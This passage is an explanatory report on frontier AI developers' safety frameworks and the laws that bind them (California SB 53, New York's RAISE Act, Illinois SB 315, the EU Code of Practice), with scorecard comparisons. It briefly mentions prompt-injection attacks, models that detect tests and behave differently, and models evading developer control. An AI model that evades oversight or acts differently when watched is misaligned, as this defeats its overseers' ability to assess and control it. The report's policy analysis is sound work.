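# Mandated risk-management and safety-budgeting frameworks at AI developers: adoption, durability and enforcement

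## What the mandates ask for and how to tell whether they take hold

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Each law that covers them sets its own threshold for computing power or revenue. Since 2023, legislatures, governments and the companies' own leaders have told them to plan for severe risks by writing down which dangers they foresee, at what point a model needs stronger protection, and who decides on its release. A company can write an excellent plan and still do what it would have done anyway, so the practical test is whether it makes different decisions because of the mandate, and for how long.

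Mandates are requirements imposed from above, and those on AI developers come from three sources. The first is law. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish their risk-management plans. The second is a pledge to a government. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 developers from several countries committed to publishing such plans, though no court could enforce the commitments. The third is an order from the developer's own leaders, who can also withdraw it. Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy this way in 2023, before any statute required such a policy.

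All three routes lead to a safety framework, which is a developer's written policy on how it identifies, measures, limits and governs severe risks from its models.

### Regulating the plan

Rules that require firms to plan for their own hazards predate modern AI. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, classified rules by the stage of a firm's work that they regulate. A technology standard prescribes equipment or steps, while a performance standard prescribes a result and lets the firm decide how to achieve it. Management-based regulation applies earlier, at the planning stage. The firm must study the hazard and write a plan to address it, but it chooses the measures. Coglianese and Lazer argue that this suits industries where regulators can neither measure the harm cheaply nor write one technical rule for firms that differ widely and change fast. Coglianese and Crum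 (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, argue that AI fits this description because one model can have many different uses and developers keep changing it.

Similar mandates in other fields have a decent but not overwhelming record. Coglianese and Crum cite studies that found less toxic air pollution under state prevention-planning laws and fewer foodborne illnesses under food-safety planning rules. In *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, Coglianese and Nash judged the gains unlikely to be large or reliable enough to make such strategies the mainstay of environmental protection.

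Coglianese and Lazer use a small model of incentives to explain why compulsory planning would change what a firm does. C is the cost of planning, and M is what the firm gains or loses by carrying out the plan. The firm learns M only after planning, so beforehand it has only an expectation, E(M).

- If E(M) exceeds C and M turns out positive, the firm plans and acts without any order.
- If E(M) falls short of C but M turns out positive, an order to plan is enough. The firm discovers gains that it would not have bothered to look for.
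- If E(M) exceeds C but M turns out negative, the firm plans unprompted and then needs a push to follow through.
- If E(M) falls short of C and M is negative too, the regulator has to enforce both the planning and the follow-through. Coglianese and Lazer think this is probably the commonest case.

A Massachusetts law requires firms that use large quantities of toxic chemicals to draw up reduction plans, but does not require them to follow the plans. In one survey, about 80% of facilities still reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified. This is encouraging, but the figure is self-reported and could include facilities that carried out only a small share of their projects.

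Some safeguards have a positive M for AI developers, such as those that stop a thief from copying their best model. But a safeguard that delays a release while rivals ship theirs has a negative M. The public most needs mandates for safeguards of this second kind, and an order to plan will not produce them by itself. Enforcing the plan also gives a firm a reason to write less, because it must carry out whatever it writes. Coglianese and Lazer warn that firms may skip planning they would otherwise have done, or hide options that would help the public but hurt the firm.

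Organisation theorists use the term decoupling for a gap between the formal process an organisation reports and the way it makes decisions. The familiar kind is a policy that nobody carries out, as when a developer never runs the safety tests it promised. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, widened the idea to include policies that staff follow faithfully but that do little for their stated goal. An example is a developer that runs every promised test when the tests fail to measure the danger. This kind is harder to catch because all the paperwork is in order.

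### One model's passage through a framework

Suppose a developer is training a model called Heron. (Heron and its numbers are invented; the steps are typical.)

Staff begin by identifying hazards. Most frameworks concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, on cyberattacks and on autonomous behaviour by the model, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which reviews the field for more than 30 governments and international bodies. Heron's developer picks one scenario, in which a person with no training in biology uses the model to make and release a pathogen. In what practitioners call threat modelling, the staff trace the steps that person would have to take and ask where the model's help would make the difference.

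The organisation then sets a risk tolerance, the most risk it says it will accept, ideally stated as a probability and a severity of harm. Heron's developer sets its tolerance at a one in 10,000 chance per year of an attack that kills a thousand people. No one can test a model for that risk directly, so staff translate it into a capability threshold, a level of model ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. For Heron, the threshold is the ability to coach novices through the laboratory work about as well as a specialist tutor could.

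*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) draws on practice in aviation and nuclear power to describe how a threshold should work. It pairs a key risk indicator, which measures how dangerous the model is, with a key control indicator, which measures how well the safeguards perform. Once the model reaches a set level on the risk indicator, the developer must reach the matching level on the control indicator, and risk modelling should show that doing so keeps the remaining risk within the tolerance.

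The control level means very little unless it describes an attacker who keeps trying. Suppose staff estimate that Heron, at its threshold and without protection, would bring the yearly chance of the attack to one in 100. The safeguards must then cut the risk a hundredfold. Blocking 99 forbidden requests out of 100 would not be enough, because an attacker can ask again. If each try has a 1% chance of getting through and the tries are independent, a person who tries 100 times succeeds with probability 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in an earlier update to the *International AI Safety Report*, found that prompt-injection attacks, which use specially written inputs to get round a model's safeguards, still succeeded about half the time when the attacker had ten tries.

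Few real frameworks contain such a calculation. Bengio and colleagues observed in both publications that developers mostly don't state what level of risk they consider acceptable, so readers have to infer it from the responses the developers promise.

Next, staff test the model with evaluations, which are standard sets of tasks, and with red-teaming, in which people or automated systems attack the model to find its weaknesses. Some developers set a warning level below the threshold so that they have time to react. Good results can be misleading. Red teams with little time or access miss weaknesses, and Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly detect tests and behave differently during them.

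Heron's results are ambiguous. It helps with most of the laboratory steps, and staff cannot rule out that it has crossed the threshold. In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reported the same uncertainty about biological weapons and applied stronger safeguards as a precaution.

The developer is now committed to the safeguards that its framework attached to the threshold, an arrangement called an if-then commitment. For Heron, the safeguards are security against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), filters on what users can ask and receive, and monitoring for misuse. Developers differ a good deal in what they promise. In the versions that Bengio and colleagues compared for their 2026 report, Meta promised not to release a model at its "high" risk level and to stop development at "critical". Amazon promised only to withhold public deployment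 until it had "appropriate" mitigations in place, which leaves most of the decision to Amazon.

Once the safeguards are built, staff assess the remaining risk. They may write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. Someone with authority reads it and decides whether to release the system. Under NVIDIA's framework, for example, only an independent committee could approve a system with the highest risk score. Stelling and colleagues hold that if the safeguards fall short, the framework should commit the developer to pausing development or deployment until they are good enough.

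Finally, the developer publishes a system card, a report that describes the model, its test results and its limits. It may also have to give documents to a regulator. For example, companies that sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice supply their frameworks to the EU AI Office. Any new hazards found by monitoring after release should then go back to the start of the process.

### Four tests of adoption

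Heron's developer can produce documents for each of these steps. Adoption means putting a required process in place, which can range from publishing a document to using it in decisions. The tests below are ordered from easiest to hardest.

1. The process is written down. A reader can check this in an afternoon by looking for named hazards, thresholds, safeguards and decision-makers. By November 2025 at least 12 companies had published or announced frameworks, though even as documents these were thin (Stelling and colleagues gave the median framework 18% against their criteria).

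2. The process has staff and money. Evidence would include a named officer with the job of running it, a headcount, and computing power that product teams cannot take back in a busy month. A budget figure at one date is weak evidence. A figure that survives a bad quarter is better.

3. Decision-makers use it. The test results should carry an earlier date than the release decision, and minutes should show executives discussing them. Best of all is a decision that came out differently: a launch the company narrowed or postponed after reading the results. The precautionary safeguards of 2025 are evidence of this kind, with the reservation that the companies themselves supplied the account and might have added some of the protections anyway.

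4. The process holds when following it is costly. This takes an occasion, such as a rival's launch, a large customer waiting, or a new chief executive with other priorities. If the developer delays Heron by two months and loses sales to a competitor, the framework has passed. If Heron was never going to be ready sooner, the delay proves nothing.

The last test matters most for the incentive problem in Coglianese and Lazer's model because it looks at the cases where M is negative. It is also slow, since a framework can go years without a real conflict between safety and revenue, and during that time a sincere developer and an insincere one may behave identically. It takes several such conflicts to judge durability, meaning whether the process keeps affecting decisions after leaders change, attention fades or compliance becomes costly.

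### Four ways a mandate ends

A mandate's end is easiest to observe when it is repealed, because repeal requires a signed document. President Biden's Executive Order 14,110 of October 2023 led the White House budget office to call on federal agencies to assess the AI they used and to test it at least annually in real conditions. President Trump later rescinded the order. The date of a repeal shows when the obligation ended, but not when, or whether, the people doing the work stopped.

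A mandate is diluted when it stays in place but its content is weakened. This shows up when successive versions of the text are compared, for example when a threshold disappears or "we will" becomes "we may consider". Stelling and colleagues note that xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, while the final version of August 2025 did not. xAI's Grok 4 model, released the month before, exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber evaluations. Even when the timing looks bad, a company can have honest reasons for dropping a threshold, for instance that the test behind it was a poor measure. Unless developers publish the reasons for their changes, outsiders have trouble telling whether a change improves the framework or weakens it.

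A mandate can also lead to compliance only on paper, even when its text is unchanged and companies file every document on time. Coglianese and Crum warn that without continuing oversight and audits, firms may "go through the motions". Evidence of this would include plans that staff wrote after the decisions they were supposed to inform, or years of risk assessments that never changed a release. Companies keep such records internally, but outsiders can occasionally see part of the failure. For example, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card even though its framework promised to share evaluation results.

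The best outcome for a mandate is that its practices become routine, but this is easy to mistake for repeal. The label disappears and the special office closes, while engineers keep running the same tests because that is now how they build models. An investigator therefore has to check whether anyone still runs the tests before release and whether a bad result can still stop the launch, whatever the process is called. The same applies to older mandates. Someone who searched only for the name of the Planning-Programming-Budgeting System (PPBS), which tied US agencies' budgets to multi-year plans and analysis of alternatives, would miss any analysts who kept comparing alternatives under another heading.

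### What outsiders can see

Meat processors in the United States go through much the same steps as Heron's developer. Under HACCP (Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points), a processor lists its hazards, finds the points in production where it can control them, sets a limit at each point, and records what it does when a reading exceeds it. The Department of Agriculture does not approve the plan in advance, but its inspectors can read it, go through the firm's records and take their own samples of the meat. They can then compare what the firm promised with what it did, and both with the condition of the product.

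People outside an AI developer can usually see only its plan. The company keeps budgets, minutes and unpublished test results private, and it chooses most of what goes into a system card. Bengio and colleagues noted in February 2026 that outside assessments of compliance were still limited because most frameworks were recent, public information was scarce and no standardised external audit existed. Stelling and colleagues faced the same limits, so their scores may underrate a company that does careful work but publishes little, and overrate one that publishes detailed commitments and ignores them. They acknowledge that outsiders cannot tell the two apart without independent audits.

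## How laws bind developers to their own safety frameworks

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year after he vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047. The law firm Goodwin (2025), in *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, described SB 53 as the first frontier AI safety legislation in the country. The law requires a large developer to write, publish and follow its own safety framework, but it sets almost no technical requirements. The state can sue a developer that doesn't comply. New York and Illinois have since passed laws that reuse most of California's wording.

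### Who and what SB 53 covers

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) applies to anyone who trains, or starts to train, a "frontier model", defined as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The total includes operations used for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes. If the developer of Heron, the invented model from the previous section, spends 8 × 10^25 operations on the original training run and 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, neither stage exceeds the threshold alone. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, however, so SB 53 applies to the developer.

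The heavier duties apply only to "large frontier developers", those that together with their affiliates had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. A smaller company with a frontier model must publish a short report at release and report serious incidents, but it does not need a framework. Legislators wrote in their findings that they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. Revenue is a rough test for this, because a well-funded laboratory could train a very capable model before it sold anything.

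Few models exceed the computing threshold so far. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections of about 30 such models by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. It also notes that the state laws apply to any developer whose models people in those states can use, even if the developer's offices are elsewhere. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions, but only the legislature can change them.

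The law is also narrow about which dangers count. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve one of the following:

- the model gives expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
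- the model, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

Heron's pathogen scenario easily meets the definition, but bad medical advice that harmed people one at a time would not, however many it harmed. The definition also excludes risks from information that people could find in much the same form elsewhere, which gives developers some room to argue about what their model added.

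### From the written framework to the release

A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its framework. The framework has to describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects:

1. using national, international and industry standards;
2. defining thresholds for dangerous capabilities and assessing models against them;
3. applying safeguards based on those assessments;
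4. reviewing the assessments and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company;
5. using third parties to assess the risks and the safeguards;
6. updating the framework, including what triggers an update;
7. securing unreleased model weights;
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
9. setting up internal governance to make sure that all this happens;
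10. managing catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets round oversight.

This list matches the steps Heron went through fairly well, but it contains no numbers. Heron's developer could have set its risk tolerance at one in 100 per year instead of one in 10,000 and still covered all ten subjects, and nothing in the list would have made that figure unlawful. The legislature defined how much harm counts as a catastrophe but let each company choose the probability of one it will accept.

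SB 53's requirement that large developers comply with their own frameworks is the biggest change from the earlier voluntary frameworks, under which a company that broke a promise risked its reputation. A large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" is liable to a civil penalty, which only California's Attorney General can seek.

A developer can still change its framework. It must review the framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". If it makes a material change at any other time, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Suppose a developer deletes a safeguard commitment on 1 March, releases a model on 5 March, and publishes the new framework and its justification on 31 March, which meets the deadline. The statute doesn't require a waiting period or anyone's approval, and it sets no standard for judging the justification.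 A court might decide that the old public version still bound the developer on 5 March, but the statute doesn't settle this.

Before or when it releases a model, every frontier developer must publish a transparency report with basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the extent of third-party evaluators' involvement, and the other steps it took to fulfil its framework. A system card that contains all this is enough. The developer may redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the unredacted text for five years. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, although statements made reasonably and in good faith are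 exempt.

Checks at release come too late for some dangers. A company might use Heron on its own engineering work for six months before any customer sees it, and the law's definition of "deploy" covers only making a model available to outsiders. SB 53 therefore has a separate rule for internal use. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses, the developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from that use. The office keeps the summaries confidential, and they are exempt from California's public-records law, so officials can learn of dangers that customers and journalists can't. But the developer has to summarise only the assessments it has made, so how much officials learn depends on how often and how thoroughly its framework commits it to assess these risks.

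### Why let developers write the rules?

The design goes back to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani and colleagues, 2025), which a working group wrote to guide state policy. Its principles rest on an "ethos of trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), the Carnegie Endowment's guide to putting SB 53 into practice, defends this approach at greater length.

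Part of the defence of this approach is that frontier companies hold much of the technical expertise, so the law lets them design their own risk management but requires them to disclose the evidence behind it. This fits Coglianese and Lazer's case for regulating companies' plans.

The pace of change is another reason laws rely on developers' own frameworks. Singer and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may lock in policies that don't work, while those that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. A test named in a 2025 statute could have become useless once models learned to recognise it. A company can replace a test in its own framework without waiting for the legislature.

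They also expect disclosure to build up evidence for better laws later. This part of the case depends most on how California carries out the statute. The legislature found developers' voluntary reporting too inconsistent, yet SB 53 lets each company choose its own thresholds and methods, so two reports can both comply and still be impossible to compare. Singer and colleagues treat the level of detail in frameworks as one of the main choices California still has to make. The guide discloses that several people who worked on it have since taken jobs with interested parties: one of its writers is now at Anthropic, another is at California's Office of Emergency Services, and a member of its advisory group is at OpenAI.

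The objection to letting developers write their own rules is that it rewards vague promises. Suppose two developers, Ash and Birch, have equally dangerous models. Ash promises not to release its model unless its filters withstand expert attackers for 200 hours. Birch promises to apply "safeguards that we consider appropriate". Attackers break both sets of filters after 150 hours, and both companies release anyway. Ash has clearly broken its framework and therefore the law. Birch has a decent defence, even though its model is no safer. Ash's lawyers will probably advise it to use vaguer wording in its next framework.

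Coglianese and Lazer warned about this incentive to write less, and SB 53 strengthens it by penalizing a firm for not following the exact words it chose.

Defenders of the law can reply that Birch has to publish. It can't tell customers that its filters are excellent if it knows they failed, and reporters can compare its framework with Ash's. Akerman, another law firm, compared the similar Illinois law to federal securities laws, under which companies disclose and the public makes its own judgement. The comparison is limited because an investor who ignores a bad prospectus mostly loses his own money, while the people a pathogen would kill never had a choice between Ash and Birch. Their judgement of the two frameworks therefore puts no commercial pressure on either company.

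The 30-day rule is a better reply to the objection, at least for companies that already have precise commitments. Ash can switch to Birch's vaguer wording only if it does so publicly and gives a reason, which could embarrass it, particularly shortly before a launch. The rule has little effect on Birch, which never made precise commitments. On the text alone, the objection seems right, because SB 53 makes precise promises enforceable but doesn't require anyone to make them. The frameworks published since January 2026 could show whether developers respond as Ash's lawyers would.

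A legislature could deal with Birch by setting a minimum standard for what a framework promises. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a proposal for a federal regime from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would require frameworks "meeting federal standards", with government examinations and accredited private verifiers to check them. But someone in government would then need to know what a good framework looks like. The case for letting companies write their own rules rests on the claim that they hold most of this knowledge. That claim is weaker than it was, since governments can now read a dozen or more published frameworks and borrow from the best of them.

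### What Europe, New York and Illinois do differently

The European Union has something like an outside standard. Its AI Act imposes binding obligations on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the European Commission's *GPAI Code of Practice* page describes as a small number of the most advanced models. Providers can follow the Code to show that they meet these obligations, or they can show it by other means, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

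A company that signs the Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (European Commission, 2025) commits to create, implement and update a "state-of-the-art" framework to ensure that systemic risks from its models are "acceptable". The chapter adds that signatories will often need to use at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk.

The EU's "state of the art" standard is stricter for Birch than SB 53 is. If other developers routinely test their filters against expert attackers and Birch doesn't, the EU AI Office can ask why Birch's method is good enough. The standard can also change without an amendment to the law. But because it is relative, regulators would find it harder to show that any one developer had fallen behind if all of them cut back testing in the same year, unless regulators judged them by what researchers knew to be possible instead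 of by what companies were doing.

New York followed California with a similar law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025 and a negotiated amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley. The amendment brought the Act closer to SB 53. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that it replaced the original computing-power definition of a large developer with California's $500 million revenue test, which left fewer companies with the full duties, and cut the maximum penalties.

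The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* covers the same ten subjects, but a New York framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" them, while a California framework describes how the developer "approaches" them. The difference may matter because a one-line description of a threshold might satisfy a duty to describe an approach but would be much harder to pass off as detail. New York also set up an office in its Department of Financial Services with the power to write rules. The office may consider further reporting requirements, including one that developers send it their frameworks. New York could therefore tighten its requirements without new legislation, whereas SB 53 gives no California agency a comparable general power to write rules about frameworks.

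Illinois's law adds an independent audit of large developers. The bill, SB 315, passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* page. The governor signed it on 6 July 2026, and Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) identifies the audit as the feature that California and New York lack. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer must hire an auditor every year from 2028 to report on whether it has substantially complied with the Act's framework and transparency duties. The developer must also publish its risk summaries in a machine-readable format, which should make them a little easier to compare.

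The audit is much more useful against a company that ignores a good framework than against one whose framework promises too little. The auditor's report covers compliance, deviations and internal controls, but the Act doesn't require the auditor to judge whether the company promised enough. A vague framework also gives the auditor less to check.

| Rule | Covered firms | Framework contents | Resource duties | Freedom to amend | Required audit | Start date |
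|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Framework duties for developers with a model above 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million | Ten subjects; how the developer "approaches" each | None | Free to amend; must publish material changes and reasons within 30 days | None | 1 January 2026 |
| EU Code, Safety and Security chapter | Providers of models with systemic risk that choose to sign | Processes and measures to keep systemic risk "acceptable", at the state of the art | "Appropriate" resources; no minimum amount | May update, but must keep the framework state-of-the-art | No yearly audit like Illinois's; the Commission can request information and access to models | AI Act rules from 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
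| New York RAISE Act | Same thresholds as California, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Same ten subjects, "in detail" | None for safety work; developers share the regulator's costs | Same as California | None | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same thresholds as California | Same ten subjects; how the developer "approaches" each | None for safety work; developers pay a fee to the state | Same as California | Independent audit every year | Disclosure statements from 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |

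CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison covering the period to June 2026, found a rough consensus on the broad outline of frontier regulation but disagreement over definitions and scope. The three state laws differ less than most, so a company that writes a detailed framework for New York can probably use it in all three states.

### None of them sets a safety budget

No row of the table includes a minimum amount of money, staff or computing power for safety. The closest requirement in SB 53 is the ninth subject, "instituting internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes". New York and Illinois use the same words. A company with two safety staff could satisfy that clause on paper by describing its governance practices, though it might then struggle to carry out the rest of its framework.

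The European Code comes closer, because its Measure 8.2 commits signatories to allocate resources "appropriate" to the systemic risks from their models, including staff, money and computing power. The measure sets no figure, but it ties the resources to the risks. If a signatory's models became much more capable over two years while its safety team stayed the same size, it would need to explain why its resources were still appropriate.

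The Illinois Act addresses resources indirectly, by requiring the auditor to assess the developer's internal controls, including its "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for carrying them out. An auditor could reasonably report that a safety chief with no staff and no say over release dates has not been empowered. The Act doesn't specify what the company would then have to give her.

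The state laws make developers pay for some oversight. New York will divide the cost of administering its Act, including the state's safety staff, among the large developers in proportionate shares, and Illinois charges a fee with its disclosure statement. New York has no rule about how many safety staff a developer must employ.

A developer could still create a binding safety budget for itself. Suppose Heron's developer writes into its framework that it will reserve 5% of its computing power for testing and improving safeguards against catastrophic risks. Because SB 53 requires the company to comply with its framework, the 5% becomes a legal duty until the company amends the framework. If the chief executive only announces the 5% in a speech, the company has no legal duty to reserve it, although the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic-risk management might apply if the figure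 were false. A developer that sincerely wants to bind itself can therefore do so through its framework, but the resulting legal duty also gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep the number out.

### The White House accord and federal pre-emption

A year to the day after Newsom signed SB 53, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on advanced AI (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding".

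The accord calls for an external auditor and a board committee. California's SB 53 requires neither, and Illinois will not require audits until 2028. But a company can stop following the accord without publishing a new version or giving a reason. A signatory that wanted to show its pledge would last could add both commitments to its SB 53 framework, which would allow California to enforce them.

The state laws may not last in their present form either. SB 53 does not apply "to the extent that it is preempted by federal law". Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes an executive order that directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard". The firm thought the California and New York laws could be prime targets. The administration's National Policy Framework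 for AI also calls for pre-emption of state laws that regulate AI development. Neither the order nor the framework overrides a state statute, which would take an act of Congress, a valid federal rule or a court decision.

By the summer of 2026, Congress had several models to choose from. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) lists three developments from early June: a new executive order on advanced AI, a blueprint from OpenAI for a federal framework, and a bipartisan draft bill, the Great American AI Act, from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan. According to DLA Piper (2026), the draft bill would have the federal government license and oversee the independent organisations that large developers hire to audit them. In November, Singer and colleagues described the federal government as still grappling with these questions and California as just beginning its own implementation.

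California and Illinois have prepared for a federal regime in different ways. California lets its Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard in place of the state's incident reports only, so developers must still write and follow a framework. Illinois would let a federal regime stand in for its whole Act if the federal rules are substantially equivalent and require independent audits at least as strict as its own.

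## What developers have adopted on paper and in their organisation

Most frontier developers had a safety framework before any law required one. Anthropic's was the first, in September 2023. Sixteen companies promised at Seoul to publish one, and four more have since joined them, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a review by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. The edition online in June 2026 counted 12 companies with a published framework. Stelling and colleagues list them as Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI.

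Of the other eight of the 20 signatories, six had published nothing by December 2025, according to METR's list of the documents, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The six were 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI (Z.ai). IBM had summarised its existing governance practices without including a plan for severe risks, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices.

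The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks, scored nine leading developers in its *AI Safety Index* (2026), using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Mistral, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud still had no public framework. The three Chinese companies had signed a domestic pledge to name a leader responsible for AI safety and set up specialist teams. Whether SB 53 requires any of the four to publish a framework depends on their revenue and how much computing power they use for training.

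So far, the laws seem to have changed developers' risk-management frameworks more than the number of companies that have one. Twelve companies already had a framework in late 2025, before SB 53 took effect. Anthropic published a second document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, that December. The Future of Life Institute found that the five American developers in its index had published or updated fuller frameworks as compliance deadlines in the United States and Europe approached.

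### What companies did with an earlier pledge

The White House commitments of 2023 show what companies disclosed after making a promise to a government that no law enforced. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more in September and Apple the following year. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. They then looked for evidence that each company had met each indicator in documents the company itself had published before the end of 2024, ignoring leaks and press reports.

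Companies scored 53% on average, ranging from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Companies that signed earlier tended to score higher.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average score was 17%. Wang and colleagues looked for cybersecurity practices for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which employees could access the weights. Across these three indicators, the 16 companies earned about eight of 48 possible points. Eleven companies, including Meta and NVIDIA, earned none.

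The 17% is weak evidence about security. A company has good reason to keep thieves from learning how it guards its weights, and most of the commitments didn't require companies to publish what they did. Some signatories also hardly develop models, so they had few weights to protect. Still, Wang and colleagues think companies could disclose more without weakening their security, and the White House set up no way to check compliance in private either. The scores also don't measure the pledge's effect, because a company that already ran red-teaming exercises before July 2023 could earn the points for red-teaming without changing anything.

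### Scores for the 12 frameworks

Stelling and colleagues examined the narrower question of what the frameworks commit companies to do. They scored all 12 against 65 weighted criteria in four equally weighted groups, covering how a company identifies risks, analyses them, treats them and governs the process. On each criterion, a framework could score from 0%, for no mention, to 100%, for the highest possible standard. The wording "we may consider" scored lower than "we will".

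Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. G42, an Emirati company, scored 24%, though SaferAI, which produced the study, had helped write G42's framework. Meta scored 21%, Google DeepMind 20%, xAI 16% and Cohere, the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%.

These scores are low, but the standard is demanding and comes from industries that have had decades to learn how to manage risk. For a fairer comparison, Stelling and colleagues combined the best score any company achieved on each criterion into a hypothetical framework. It would include, for example, Amazon's description of its security measures, OpenAI's advisory committee and G42's risk committee. This composite scored 54%, three times the median and 20 points above Anthropic. Every part of it already existed in some company's published framework, so a lack of know-how can explain only part of the low scores.

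That excuse is more plausible for risk analysis than for governance. On risk analysis, even the composite scored only 39%. No company stated its risk tolerance as a probability and a severity, and the methods for doing this well may not exist. On governance, the composite scored 75%, while the median was 20%. Banks have long had boards, risk officers and auditors, and a developer could copy them. But a practice that works at one company may not suit another, and a company far from the frontier can make ambitious promises that it rarely has to keep.

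The study scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (May 2025), version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, and xAI's August 2025 framework. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since replaced those versions, so Anthropic's 34% score is for a policy no longer in force.

A low score doesn't prove weak practice. Google DeepMind scored 12% on governance, partly because version 3.0 of its framework referred to an "appropriate governance function" where version 2.0 had named three internal councils. Those councils may have continued to meet. Similarly, Anthropic described open-ended red-teaming in a 2022 research paper, but the study gave no credit for work that a developer hadn't committed to continuing in its framework.

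A developer's ranking depends on which evidence a scorecard counts. Stelling and colleagues put Meta a point ahead of Google DeepMind, while AI Lab Watch, which also counts published research and evidence from model releases, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Meta had written more explicit commitments, but Google DeepMind had published more evidence of safety work. Stelling and colleagues also checked only whether a framework described a process, not whether the process was good, so a company could earn points for defining a capability threshold that it had set far too high.

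The Future of Life Institute used newer documents and a looser method. Seven outside experts read the evidence on each company, including survey answers from five of them, and gave letter grades without fixed weights. For safety frameworks, Anthropic got a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which have no framework, each got a D- because the reviewers gave them some credit for having dedicated safety teams. The institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, so the panel in effect rated a published framework with little organisation behind it about one notch above a safety team with no framework.

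### Who decides on a release

Industries with long experience of risk usually separate three jobs. Some managers own a risk and decide how much of it to take. Others advise and challenge them, and auditors check the work of both. The percentages in the rest of this section are Stelling and colleagues' scores for each framework's description of a particular role. The table shows the arrangements at five frontier developers, based on the later versions of the frameworks that the Future of Life Institute examined.

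| Developer and framework | Who decides on a release | Who advises or challenges | Who can overrule the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.2 (April 2026) | Chief executive, with the Responsible Scaling Officer | The same officer; staff feedback | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve in one special case; otherwise unclear |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 (April 2025) | OpenAI's leadership | Safety Advisory Group | Safety and Security Committee of the board |
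| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 (April 2026) | An unnamed "appropriate governance function" | No dedicated risk officer or committee specified | Nobody named |
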